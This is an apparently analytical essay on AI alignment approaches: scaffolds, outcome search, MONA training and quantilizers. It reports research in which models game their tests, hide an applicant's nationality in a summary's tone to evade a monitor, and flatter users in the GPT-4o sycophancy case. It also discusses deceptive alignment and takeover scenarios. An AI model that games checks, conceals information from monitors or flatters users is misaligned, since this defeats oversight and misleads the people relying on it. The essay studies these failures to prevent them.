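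In training, a machine did the searching and people chose what it searched for. Byrnes remarks in the comments on his February essay that reinforcement learning practitioners normally write the reward function, rather than finding it through a blind outer search as evolution found the human one. OpenAI describes something between design and blind search. It says it is always experimenting with new signals, and that it tests many small adjustments to training separately before combining them. People have a reason for trying each adjustment, but they decide whether to keep it based on its results.

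The release decision concerned one finished model. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users given the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concern was with its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. Holding the update back would have meant relying on the testers' impressions alone. OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, and later called that the wrong decision.

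The testers noticed something that no score measured, as advocates of human designers expect people to do. This made no difference because the company gave the scores more weight.

The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looks. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the things these tests measure. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so a test that counted them was likely to go well whether or not the model had improved. If a fault arises because users like being agreed with, any later check based on what users like will tend to miss it.

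OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch based on testers' impressions even when the A/B tests look good, and that it will test for sycophancy before release. Both changes seem sensible, but we can't judge from one failure how reliable the testers' impressions are. The testers may also have felt that several harmless updates were slightly off, and people reviewing a bad launch have no reason to count those.

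### Faults that designers do not see

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) accepts that people in most technical fields make progress by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. If that works for AI safety, he expects humanity to survive. But he objects that this process removes only the faults that designers can see.

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same problems as before, and the executive can no longer find out about them. Rewarding whoever has the fewest visible errors is enough to cause this, even if nobody is dishonest. Wentworth thinks that training on human feedback similarly fixes some faults but favours those that people systematically overlook, even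 in a model too weak to deceive anyone. The GPT-4o update fits this description fairly well, since the users who rewarded agreeable answers did not see the agreeableness as a fault.

A designer may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works perfectly, and he shares the plans online. The design can easily be turned into a bomb, but he never thought to ask about that. Wentworth also gives the historical example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people's brains. He says a test would have had to run for decades, on a large scale, to reveal the harm.

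Asking an AI what to look for helps only if the designer can check the answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another says that the strange ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord would need an enormous amount of background knowledge to tell which is right.

These examples count more heavily against some kinds of design than others. The programmer who wrote merge sort can find a fault by reading her code, without waiting for it to sort a list wrongly. Someone who selects among trained models learns about a fault only if it affects something he measures or happens to notice. The generator falls between these cases, because its owner can read the plans but does not know enough physics to see the problem.

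Wentworth considers the objection that real organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity has survived. He replies that this is only because it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century capabilities. This is a substantial concession, because it means people can live with badly run selection as long as the things they select are not too powerful. His argument is therefore about what people select as well as how they select it.

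Another reply is that human selection is slow and reversible. Each round takes days or weeks, which gives people time to notice problems, and the previous version is still available. OpenAI's response to the sycophancy problem roughly followed this pattern. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. But slow selection can still affect many people. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

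Reversibility is a good safeguard when a fault shows up quickly, somebody recognises it, and going back undoes most of the harm. GPT-4o's flattery met these conditions well enough, but leaded petrol did not, because its harm took decades to appear and withdrawing it could not undo the brain damage. Going back also requires that the system does not resist. GPT-4o had no way to stop OpenAI from replacing it, but developers cannot assume the same of every system they might select.

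*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) defends a weaker version of the reply. The writer considers whether a team with a roughly human-level AI that mostly accepts correction could carefully improve it until it always does. The writer thinks the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail, but is not convinced that failure is certain, because watchful people could, for example, notice a sudden jump in the AI's abilities and shut it down. The writer roughly guesses that such a jump has a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception 50%, and confusion about what to aim at 70%. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

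Wentworth answered in the comments that training an AI to produce behaviour that people label as acceptable puts no direct pressure on what happens inside it. He also thinks people who measure an easy substitute for what they care about are usually wrong about how the two are related. In reply to the essay's question of whether plenty of fields make progress despite problems like this, Wentworth said that they mostly do not, and that the fields that progress have some way around the difficulty, such as a market in which enough customers can recognise a bad product.

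People who do the selecting may also not be willing to reverse it. Wentworth quotes a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which companies, police forces and legislatures all pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as profit or few complaints. For a while people notice the problems and improve the measures. Eventually the organisations that do well on the existing measures oppose changing them. They can resist correction in this way without any AI having aims of its own. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, but a company making a lot of money from a flattering model would have a reason to keep it.

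### How far hand-written programs can go

Writing the solution by hand avoids most of these problems, so it matters how much people can achieve that way. Byrnes thinks conventional programming can produce impressive feats but not superintelligence. He gives a better reason for this when he discusses his sealed box, in which AIs would have to keep making discoveries for centuries.

Something in the box has to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this decision has to depend on results, because if the AIs keep whatever seems right to them, errors will accumulate until the whole system goes badly wrong. A programmer who wants to write the inventor by hand then has two options. She can write rules for recognising a good idea, but this limits the program to the kinds of good idea she could describe in advance. Or she can have the program try ideas and keep the ones that work, which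 makes it an optimiser.

The sealed box, however, excludes human designers by stipulation. Outside it, people can keep judging new ideas themselves, as they have throughout history, while hand-written programs do the calculations. Byrnes's argument doesn't show that this would stop working, though it would go at the speed of human thought and produce only things that someone understood. Byrnes expects developers to want more than that, because he thinks there is a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AIs that can invent new sciences and industries as humans do. If this prediction about demand is right, developers will not limit themselves to hand-written programs, but that would not make those programs any less safe.

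Human designers have already stopped doing the optimising for language. Programmers spent decades writing conversational programs by hand, and none came close to what trained models can do. Anyone who wants the abilities of a language model has to accept a component that nobody wrote line by line, but they can still write the program that determines when to call the model and what to do with its answers.

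## The case for a fixed scaffold around the model

People who favour fixed scaffolds think that a few dozen lines of code that send small questions to a language model are safer than one system trained to do the whole job. Any programmer can read the code, and the goals and plans are written as sentences in a file. Each call to the model is short, so the model has little time or memory to develop a scheme of its own. The model also mostly imitates people, so it is less likely to choose a plan they would reject, such as blowing up a building to get someone out of it.

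### Services, plain-language goals and supervised steps

The engineer Eric Drexler gave an early version of the case in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and in a report of the same name the following year. He argued that people should rethink superintelligence using the systems that now exist. They had first imagined it by extrapolating from human thinking, because the AI of the time was too rudimentary to learn much from. His report describes general intelligence as a large collection of AI services, with no single agent in charge of everything. One service might translate documents and another might design chips.

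Drexler's services still search for solutions. The research organisation Ought (2022) observed in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that each service has a clearly defined role but its developers still optimise it for outcomes. A chip-design service may search very hard for a fast chip, but it can affect little else, like a chess engine.

In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), Drexler says every intelligence people have known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence in general. A sympathetic essay, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, says that rejecting anthropomorphism is central to his thinking. A commenter on that essay complained that one of Drexler's pieces was mostly "vague big metaphors that fail to explain anything mechanistically". Even if Drexler is right that AI systems don't want anything, the courier's route program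 could still send her through the ambulance bay without wanting to.

Two philosophers made a more specific case for scaffolds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, discuss programs that call a language model repeatedly for different mental tasks and keep their goals in ordinary language, where people can read them. Such a language agent behaves as though it had beliefs and desires and made plans based on them, so people can predict it much as they predict each other. The argument does not depend on the beliefs and desires being real. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents help with three problems:

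- **Reward misspecification.** A designer may write a reward that differs from what she wants. With a language agent she can write "deliver the parcels by six, and drive legally", and rely on the model to understand this as a person would.
- **Goal misgeneralisation.** A trained system may learn a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. A language agent gets its goal from a sentence, so nobody has to instil that goal by training.
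- **Uninterpretability.** Nobody can easily read a plan off the billions of numbers in a neural network, but anyone can read a plan in a text file.

In a version written for an essay competition, they estimated that the rise of language agents should make a misalignment catastrophe, given human-level AI, about ten times less likely. A reader of that version asked whether such agents would be too slow to compete. The reader also pointed out that Paul Christiano, who had worked on a similar design, worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed defences with significant drawbacks. Another critic, Yum (2024), argued that well-aligned systems are also more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replied that the paper had claimed only that language agents reduce the risk of humans losing control.

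None of these exchanges deals with selection. If the code around the model keeps the fastest plan, the sentence about driving legally won't affect the ranking.

Ought addresses this by distinguishing process-based systems from outcome-based ones. In a process-based system, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each step. In an outcome-based system, they supervise only the final results and optimise the whole system to improve them. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it, not because they had launched many telescopes and copied the best.

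Ought's main example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person:

1. Clarify the question.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Check whether each study is relevant, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
4. Throw out any study that fails a check.
5. Summarise the studies that remain.
6. If none remain, relax the question and go back to the second step.

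A language model can do each step, and a person can judge the step without knowing whether the supplements worked. Ought calls this "safety by construction", since a system that never uses outcome measures has no incentive to game them. Ought also expects the approach to help with questions whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years. One reader of Ought's essay was not persuaded, and thought it plausible that limited human supervision would do more good if people used it to specify the outcome better. That makes sense if they can specify the outcome nearly perfectly, as with a proof checker, but much less sense for the thirty-year policy.

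### One task, two scaffolds

Suppose a programmer has a slow program and wants a faster one. A procedural scaffold plans, drafts and reviews once:

```
1  plan  = model("How could this program run faster?", program)
2  draft = model("Rewrite the program using this plan", program, plan)
3  notes = model("Review this draft for mistakes", program, draft)
4  final = model("Correct the draft using these notes", draft, notes)
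5  give final to the programmer
```

The code stops at line 5 whether or not the new program is any faster. A search scaffold for the same task drafts, times, keeps the fastest and repeats:

```
1  best = program
2  repeat 10 times:
3      drafts = 100 answers to model("Make this program faster", best)
4      times  = running time of each draft that passes the tests
5      best   = the draft with the shortest time
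6  give best to the programmer
```

Outcome search begins at line 5. Line 4 only takes measurements, and a procedural scaffold could do the same to show the programmer the running time. Line 5 uses the measurements to select which draft to keep, and the loop starts the next round from that draft. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer are much larger search scaffolds built around this step.

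The model can cheat at this task by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Suppose it does this in one draft out of 1,000. The procedural scaffold writes one draft, so it starts with a cheat 0.1% of the time, and the scaffold's review may catch the cheat. The search scaffold writes 1,000 drafts, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one is a cheat. A cheat is likely to win its round, because looking up an answer is usually faster than working it out. If it does, the model spends the remaining rounds improving a cheating program.

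Repeating the selection also makes it stronger. Keeping the best of 1,000 independent drafts supplies at most 10 bits. Ten rounds of 100 drafts use the same number of calls, but each round can supply up to 6.6 bits, for a total of up to 66 bits compared with a chain of ten rewrites with no selection.

A programmer can accidentally turn the procedural scaffold into a search. If she adds "if the notes list any mistakes, go back to line 2", the scaffold will keep drafting until the reviewer lists no mistakes, and the reviewer becomes an evaluator that can be fooled. She creates the same kind of loop by hand if she reruns the unchanged code whenever the result disappoints her.

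The last step of Ought's literature review also contains a loop. This is a mild case, because the review repeats only when no study survives, not when someone dislikes the summary. But anyone who keeps relaxing a question until a study passes may end up answering a different one.

Outcome search can also enter a scaffold without appearing in any line of it. Ought gives the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. A person could follow its steps, but the system learned which queries to send from people's ratings of its final answers, and anyone reading the scaffold would see an ordinary search step.

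### Keeping outcome feedback inside each step

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a way to train a model on a task with several steps without letting the results of later steps shape the earlier ones.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

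An early action therefore gets credit for everything it makes possible, which can include interfering with a later evaluation. MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the action's results. A model trained this way can still follow a long plan, but only one whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

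Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a system needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. Using a simple model of the two training methods, they prove that a MONA-trained system has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval, for example by misleading the overseer about a single step.

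They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, and within each environment both methods received the same supervision.

In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote code that had to pass those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, its test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. This earned a high reward, but the code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model sorted the list, which earned less reward but did better on the held-back tests.

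The loan environment bears more directly on scaffolds. A model summarised a fictional loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers set the correct answers to match nationality every time but the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

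The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. Given a Welsh teacher and an English teacher with identical finances, it wrote that the Welsh one had "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and that the English one had "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's accuracy dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

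This environment is a small procedural scaffold with a fixed order of steps. Both calls are short, and only a paragraph of plain English, which a monitor reads, passes between them. Training on the final result still turned that paragraph into a code. This result is the best evidence here against relying on readable text alone, even though the task is artificial.

*MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that in one run the researchers had accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in the tone, so avoiding the monitor was not the cause either. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier safety training had made it reluctant to discuss nationality openly, so the indirect route was easier to learn.

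The last environment was a toy four-by-four grid world, where a program earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. A program could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data for neural networks trained on this task, those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and those trained with MONA never did. When the researchers started MONA training from a program that always cheated, the program unlearned the trick, so MONA's success did not depend on the program never having come across the cheat.

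### What MONA leaves open and what it costs

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming environment, a model can write code that checks for each expected test input and returns the right output. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but they don't know how small that is for a model far more capable than its overseer.

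The environments were also built to produce multi-step hacking. The researchers told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it performed too well to improve much. In early versions it hardly ever tried to cheat, and both methods produced honest models. The researchers also built an environment in which two models bid against each other in auctions, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to collude. The models tried collusion for a while but did not settle on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. The experiments show that MONA works where this kind of hacking occurs, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurs.

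The overseer must also judge the plan without looking at its results, which is difficult. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the outcome when an unchanging copy of the original model read the summary and made the decision. The hacking returned because the summariser learned to sway that copy through the tone of its summaries. The follow-up describes a similar risk with prediction markets. Traders might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve a hack.

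Having a person approve every step in training is expensive, so developers would probably want a trained model to do it. Heath tried this on the grid. His best learned overseer allowed no cheating, but the program did what its designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with ideal approval. His runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original work. A program that has barely learned anything won't have learned to cheat either, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the overseer prevents it.

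How much performance MONA loses depends on how far ahead the overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval is perfect. If the approval is based on an expert's accurate estimate of how well things would go if the expert took over, MONA does at least as well as the expert. So it can do better than imitation, one step of improvement at a time.

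But MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, which optimises total reward directly. That was no loss in the programming test, where the extra reward came from cheating, but it would be in other cases, because MONA rules out strategies that people cannot understand in advance, and some of those are very good. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and fix.

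### When the parts are no longer imitators

The loan result raises a problem for anyone who puts another developer's model into a scaffold. Fixed scaffolds look safe partly because the model inside imitates people, but developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with measurable results. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* pointed out that reinforcement learning's share of training keeps growing, and thought Byrnes should be less sure that language models get their abilities from imitation.

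Byrnes distinguishes how much computing power is spent on reinforcement learning from how much the training changes the model. He cites several papers from 2025 that play down the change. He would count it as large if, for instance, a model's written reasoning turned into strings that belong to no language, or if the model solved problems that the purely imitative model would have had a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of solving with any method of sampling. He says he might be confused if a company trained a model to that point and it still wasn't ruthless.

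A scaffold's safety also depends on which outcomes the developers rewarded when training the model. A model rewarded for correct answers to single maths problems was never rewarded for slipping hints to another call. A model trained on long jobs, where it wrote notes for its own later use and got a grade at the end, has had much the same training as the loan model. In a scaffold with similar steps, its notes may convey more to the next call than to a human reader.

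Mixing a model trained on outcomes with purely imitative models would not necessarily help. In the loan experiment, only the summariser was trained on outcomes, and it still learned to influence a decision-maker that was not learning.

Defenders of fixed scaffolds can reply that developers could train the parts with something like MONA. That works for a company that trains its own models, but not for a programmer who rents one and cannot find out exactly how its developers trained it. Ought makes a more modest reply, accepting that every neural network is outcome-based to some extent, since training adjusts each part to make the whole work better. It thinks we would still be "in good shape" if most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimisation, by the time AI transforms the world.

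A fixed scaffold also does not amplify the tendencies of its parts. Suppose that, without the programmer's knowledge, training has raised the model's rate of cheating on the faster-program task from one draft in 1,000 to one in 100. The procedural scaffold's single draft then has a 1% chance of being a cheat, whereas the search scaffold has a 99.996% chance of coming across one.

### Inventing linear algebra in one-hour shifts

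Byrnes doubts that scaffolds could build new fields of knowledge. A commenter had asked him whether capable adults who could not remember anything for longer than an hour might still invent whatever they liked, with obsessive note-taking and a lot of extra effort.

Byrnes imagines recruiting people from a century before linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and asking them to invent it. Each person works for an hour, passes notes to the others and gets fired. Byrnes thinks they obviously could not do it. Linear algebra consists of interlinked concepts, including bases, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, and a newcomer needs far longer than an hour to get used to the existing ones before she can add another. Better notes or more people would not solve this, because nobody would have time to catch up with the previous person.

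Byrnes makes the same argument about scaffolds. Suppose developers had trained a language model before linear algebra existed, and someone then put the whole subject into its context window, the text a model can take into account at once. He expects that model, and later ones, to fail at tricky questions about the subject. A scaffold that invented new fields would have to keep all of them in the context window, because running a scaffold does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

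An hour may be the wrong comparison for a model, which can read a textbook in one call. The two sides disagree about whether reading it this way amounts to understanding it. Byrnes supports his view by observing that models struggle with unfamiliar complexity in everyday use, which is rather weak evidence for a claim about all future models. A fair test would need a field entirely missing from the model's training data. A model that proves new theorems in an established field does not refute him, because it learned the field's concepts in training.

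Someone could also keep retraining the model on its own discoveries, though the system would then no longer be a fixed scaffold. Byrnes replies, as he does about his sealed box, that the selection of discoveries has to depend on results. Another commenter hoped that the model could judge new material by its existing decent values, with developers training its character throughout. Byrnes expects the selection to dilute those values eventually.

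Byrnes says he is disputing what scaffolds can do, and leaves aside whether they are safe. Ought says the fundamental problem is to reduce long tasks to short ones that make sense independently. If Byrnes is right, inventing linear algebra cannot be divided this way. Speeding up a program or reviewing studies of iron supplements doesn't require a new branch of mathematics, but Ought also hopes that process-based systems will help with research on AI alignment, and some of that research may be impossible to divide too.

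Developers may also abandon a procedural scaffold even when it could do the job. Ought concedes that developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together on the final result, after which the parts no longer make sense separately. Computer vision and language processing both went this way. Ought suggests that an advanced process-based system might protect itself by having one part propose changes and another reject any that would blur the parts' roles, but it admits that this looks less stable than the pull towards outcomes. A programmer disappointed with her procedural scaffold can also make it select on outcomes without retraining anything, by adding a loop and a line of code that keeps the fastest draft.

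## The case for selecting among sampled outputs

A programmer who keeps the fastest of a thousand drafts is optimising for speed, but she can only choose from drafts the model wrote. The case for selecting among sampled outputs starts from this limit. If a model's ordinary outputs are almost never harmful, choosing among a modest number of them cannot add much danger, and we can calculate how much.

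### A limit on what selection can add

Suppose a model gives a harmful output with probability p, and someone draws n outputs independently and keeps one. Each draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. She can end up with a harmful output only if the draws include one, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

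The argument that the danger remains wherever the search happens uses the same formula, but it also assumes that exploits score highest. A defender of sampling doesn't need to assume anything about which output is selected, because the chance of harm would stay within the limit even if an enemy had built the evaluator to pick the most harmful output available.

If the probability p that a single output is harmful is one in a billion, selecting from 1,000 outputs returns a harmful one at most about one time in a million. That upper bound would reach 50% only after about 693 million draws. But if p is one in 10,000, selecting from 1,000 outputs can return a harmful one up to about 9.5% of the time. Best-of-1,000 sampling can therefore be very safe or rather risky with the same code and evaluator, so the case for it needs some reason to think that p is small.

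### Why an imitator's outputs might be safe

There is an argument that p is tiny for the worst harms. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider an advanced system that learns only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from a person. Since training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter want anyone who predicts a catastrophe to justify every step that leads to it.

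Cohen and Hutter answer six stories about how an imitator could become dangerous, most of which have some part of the imitator taking over the whole for its own ends. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that human decisions come from a planning process, so a system that imitates them well should end up containing a planner. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the worry, the system might settle on "achieve this in the best possible way" because that is often a simpler idea than "achieve this as a person would", and the best way to be sure of achieving something is to take control of everything first. They reply that no person has ever planned like that, so the training data would count against it, and that a system clever enough to take over the world should also be able to tell the two kinds of planning apart.

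Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a person reasoning about means and ends must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan inside a simulation has no effect until something carries it out. If part of an imitator works out which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured, it produces a list of emails. Nobody has explained why any part of the imitator would send them.

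In a story by Gwern Branwen, a model comes to believe that the text it has recently written is the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter point out that human authors do not know how to take over the world, so a model that imitates them would write a story in which a takeover happens, without a plan that would work. This argument is stronger for a single output than for selection among many. Someone who sampled an enormous number of these stories and kept the one with the most workable plan would be selecting for a plan that human authors could not supply.

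The best-known of the six stories comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who in 2019 described a system that behaves well in training so that training won't change its aims, and pursues them later. Cohen and Hutter say that in an imitator, the scheming part would be useful during training only for approving whatever the imitating part produces. That takes no intelligence, so training should gradually replace the schemer with something simpler. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network.

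The argument is fairly convincing about extinction, but it is weaker support for sampling than it seems. Nobody has ever controlled humanity, but that may only be because nobody has had the means, and there is no record of what people would do with them. Cohen and Hutter's other premise, that few people would accept extinction, does not rule out tyranny. People also often do lesser harms, such as flattering, exaggerating and cheating on tests, and a good imitator will do them about as often. If a model cheats in one draft out of 1,000, the limit on 1,000 draws is already far from reassuring.

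Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which they do consider an extinction risk. They say developers train these agents "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Best-of-n sampling from an imitator is between the two, because it selects for competence among human-like candidates.

### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a selection rule with a similar limit, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between imitating a human and maximising a score. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, with each action keeping its relative probability. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, and a 1-quantilizer just imitates.

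Suppose the base distribution gives an action a the probability D(a). The quantilizer throws away everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest, so it takes a with probability at most D(a)/q. Now let each action have some hidden cost that the score leaves out, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives

expected cost of quantilizing ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

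A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much hidden damage on average as the people it imitates, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These limits hold even if nobody knows what the hidden damage is. In MIRI's example, an AI that is supposed to reduce cancer could do so by increasing some other fatal disease. People trying to cure cancer almost never do this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either, even if doing it would score very well.

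Best-of-n raises an output's probability at most n times, so it has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q equal to 1/n. But the quantilizer's outputs score higher on average. The best of ten draws is on average at the 91st percentile of scores, while a random pick from the top 10% averages the 95th. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains Taylor's general result that no rule with the same limit on probabilities has a higher expected score.

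Taylor's rule also keeps the danger from growing with the number of draws. Suppose the programmer draws 1,000 outputs, ranks them and picks at random from the best 100. A harmful output has 1,000 chances to appear, but each one that appears has at most a one in 100 chance of being picked, so harm is at most ten times as likely as with a single draw. If p is one in 10,000, the chance of harm is at most 0.1%, compared with up to 9.5% when she keeps the best.

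A designer could instead subtract a penalty for unusual actions from the score and take the action with the highest total, but this rule lacks the quantilizer's guarantee. It picks the same action every time. If people rarely take that action, their behaviour gives little evidence of its hidden harms, which could be enormous. A quantilizer avoids relying on a single action by choosing at random.

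The guarantee assumes that hidden effects can be bad but not enormously good. Suppose a clinic ranks ways of running a consultation by the number of patients seen per hour. Some doctors chat to their patients, which occasionally reveals a serious illness that nobody was looking for. A quantilizer would drop the chatty consultations, and the clinic would lose a benefit it had never measured. When hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. *when to use quantilization* suggests that fully general tasks are of this kind, because an action can have complicated effects long afterwards.

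In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned its score by leaning forwards. An ordinary reinforcement learner leaned over and fell. Carey made quantilizers by training networks to copy the highest-scoring human attempts, and they did better than the reinforcement learners at all three tasks.

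Quantilizers did less well against networks that copied all the human attempts. The strictest quantilizer, which copied only the top 1%, was much better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than those networks at the other two tasks. One of these, a pinball game, was the only task that satisfied the assumptions of Taylor's guarantee. The results suggest that a guarantee against disaster may be worth little in practice if copying people was already good enough, though they don't refute the theory, because the networks tested as quantilizers only approximated one.

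### Settling for an acceptable result

Armstrong's remedies for siren worlds work in a similar way. He suggests that inspectors call a world acceptable if they would think it "pretty cool", and then choose at random among the acceptable worlds. Siren worlds and marketing worlds would qualify too, but worlds that were simply acceptable would far outnumber them. When a reader suggested taking the first world that passes, Armstrong agreed that this was better than searching a limited number of worlds for the best.

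Taking the first acceptable candidate is the same as quantilizing, with q equal to the pass rate, because drawing until something passes returns a random member of the passing fraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one world in 1,000 passes and one in a billion is a siren world, which also passes. The first world to pass is then a siren about once in a million searches. If the inspectors drew a billion worlds and kept the most impressive, they would get a siren 63% of the time.

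The inspectors could undo this protection by raising their standard. If only one world in a billion were good enough to pass, while the siren worlds still passed, the first world to pass would be a siren half the time.

A system that only needs an acceptable result might still get one by building a second system that maximises, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a modest target. MIRI answers that a quantilizer could avoid this if handing the job to a maximiser would be bizarre under its base distribution. That depends on who the base distribution imitates, because it might not be bizarre for AI developers, who quite often build systems that maximise things.

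Armstrong also considers searching a small number of candidates. A thousand random worlds would probably include no siren worlds, but they would probably include no good ones either, and he guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion. He therefore suggests searching among realistic options. If people pick 25 yes-or-no decisions that matter for the future, the combinations give 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, possible worlds. Because people chose the decisions for their importance, these worlds are much more likely to include an acceptable one than 33.5 million random worlds are.

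This illustrates how a better source of candidates can replace a larger search. However, choosing from 33.5 million candidates is still 25 bits of selection, and Armstrong has no estimate of how common marketing worlds are among realistic options. He also requires that, if any of the decisions are about which AIs to switch on, none of those AIs is itself optimising to pass the inspection. Otherwise, the small search would contain a much larger one.

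### When nobody knows p

Testing can show that p, the chance that a single sampled output is harmful, is fairly small, but showing that it is tiny takes a long time. If a team inspects a million outputs and finds nothing harmful, it can be 95% confident only that p is below about three in a million. The chance that best-of-1,000 selection returns a harmful output is then at most about 0.3%. To show that p is below one in a billion, the team would have to inspect about three billion outputs and be able to recognise any harmful ones.

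A model trained on people who never do the harmful thing may still need testing. The main argument for this is in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which Hutter also worked on, although he and Cohen think that pure imitators are safe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues observe that a predictor of safe people is less safe than the people themselves. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor cannot rule much out, so it gives some probability to acts that the people would never commit. Some of the variety in its outputs therefore comes from its own ignorance rather than from differences between people, and selection can favour outputs from either source.

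Suppose a trusted doctor would never prescribe a certain dangerous dose, and a model of the doctor gives that dose a probability of one in a million. This is an excellent prediction, but picking the best of 1,000 samples from the model can raise the probability to about one in 1,000. Picking from 1,000 of the doctor's own prescriptions would leave it at zero, so the doctor's safe record does not carry over to outputs selected from the model.

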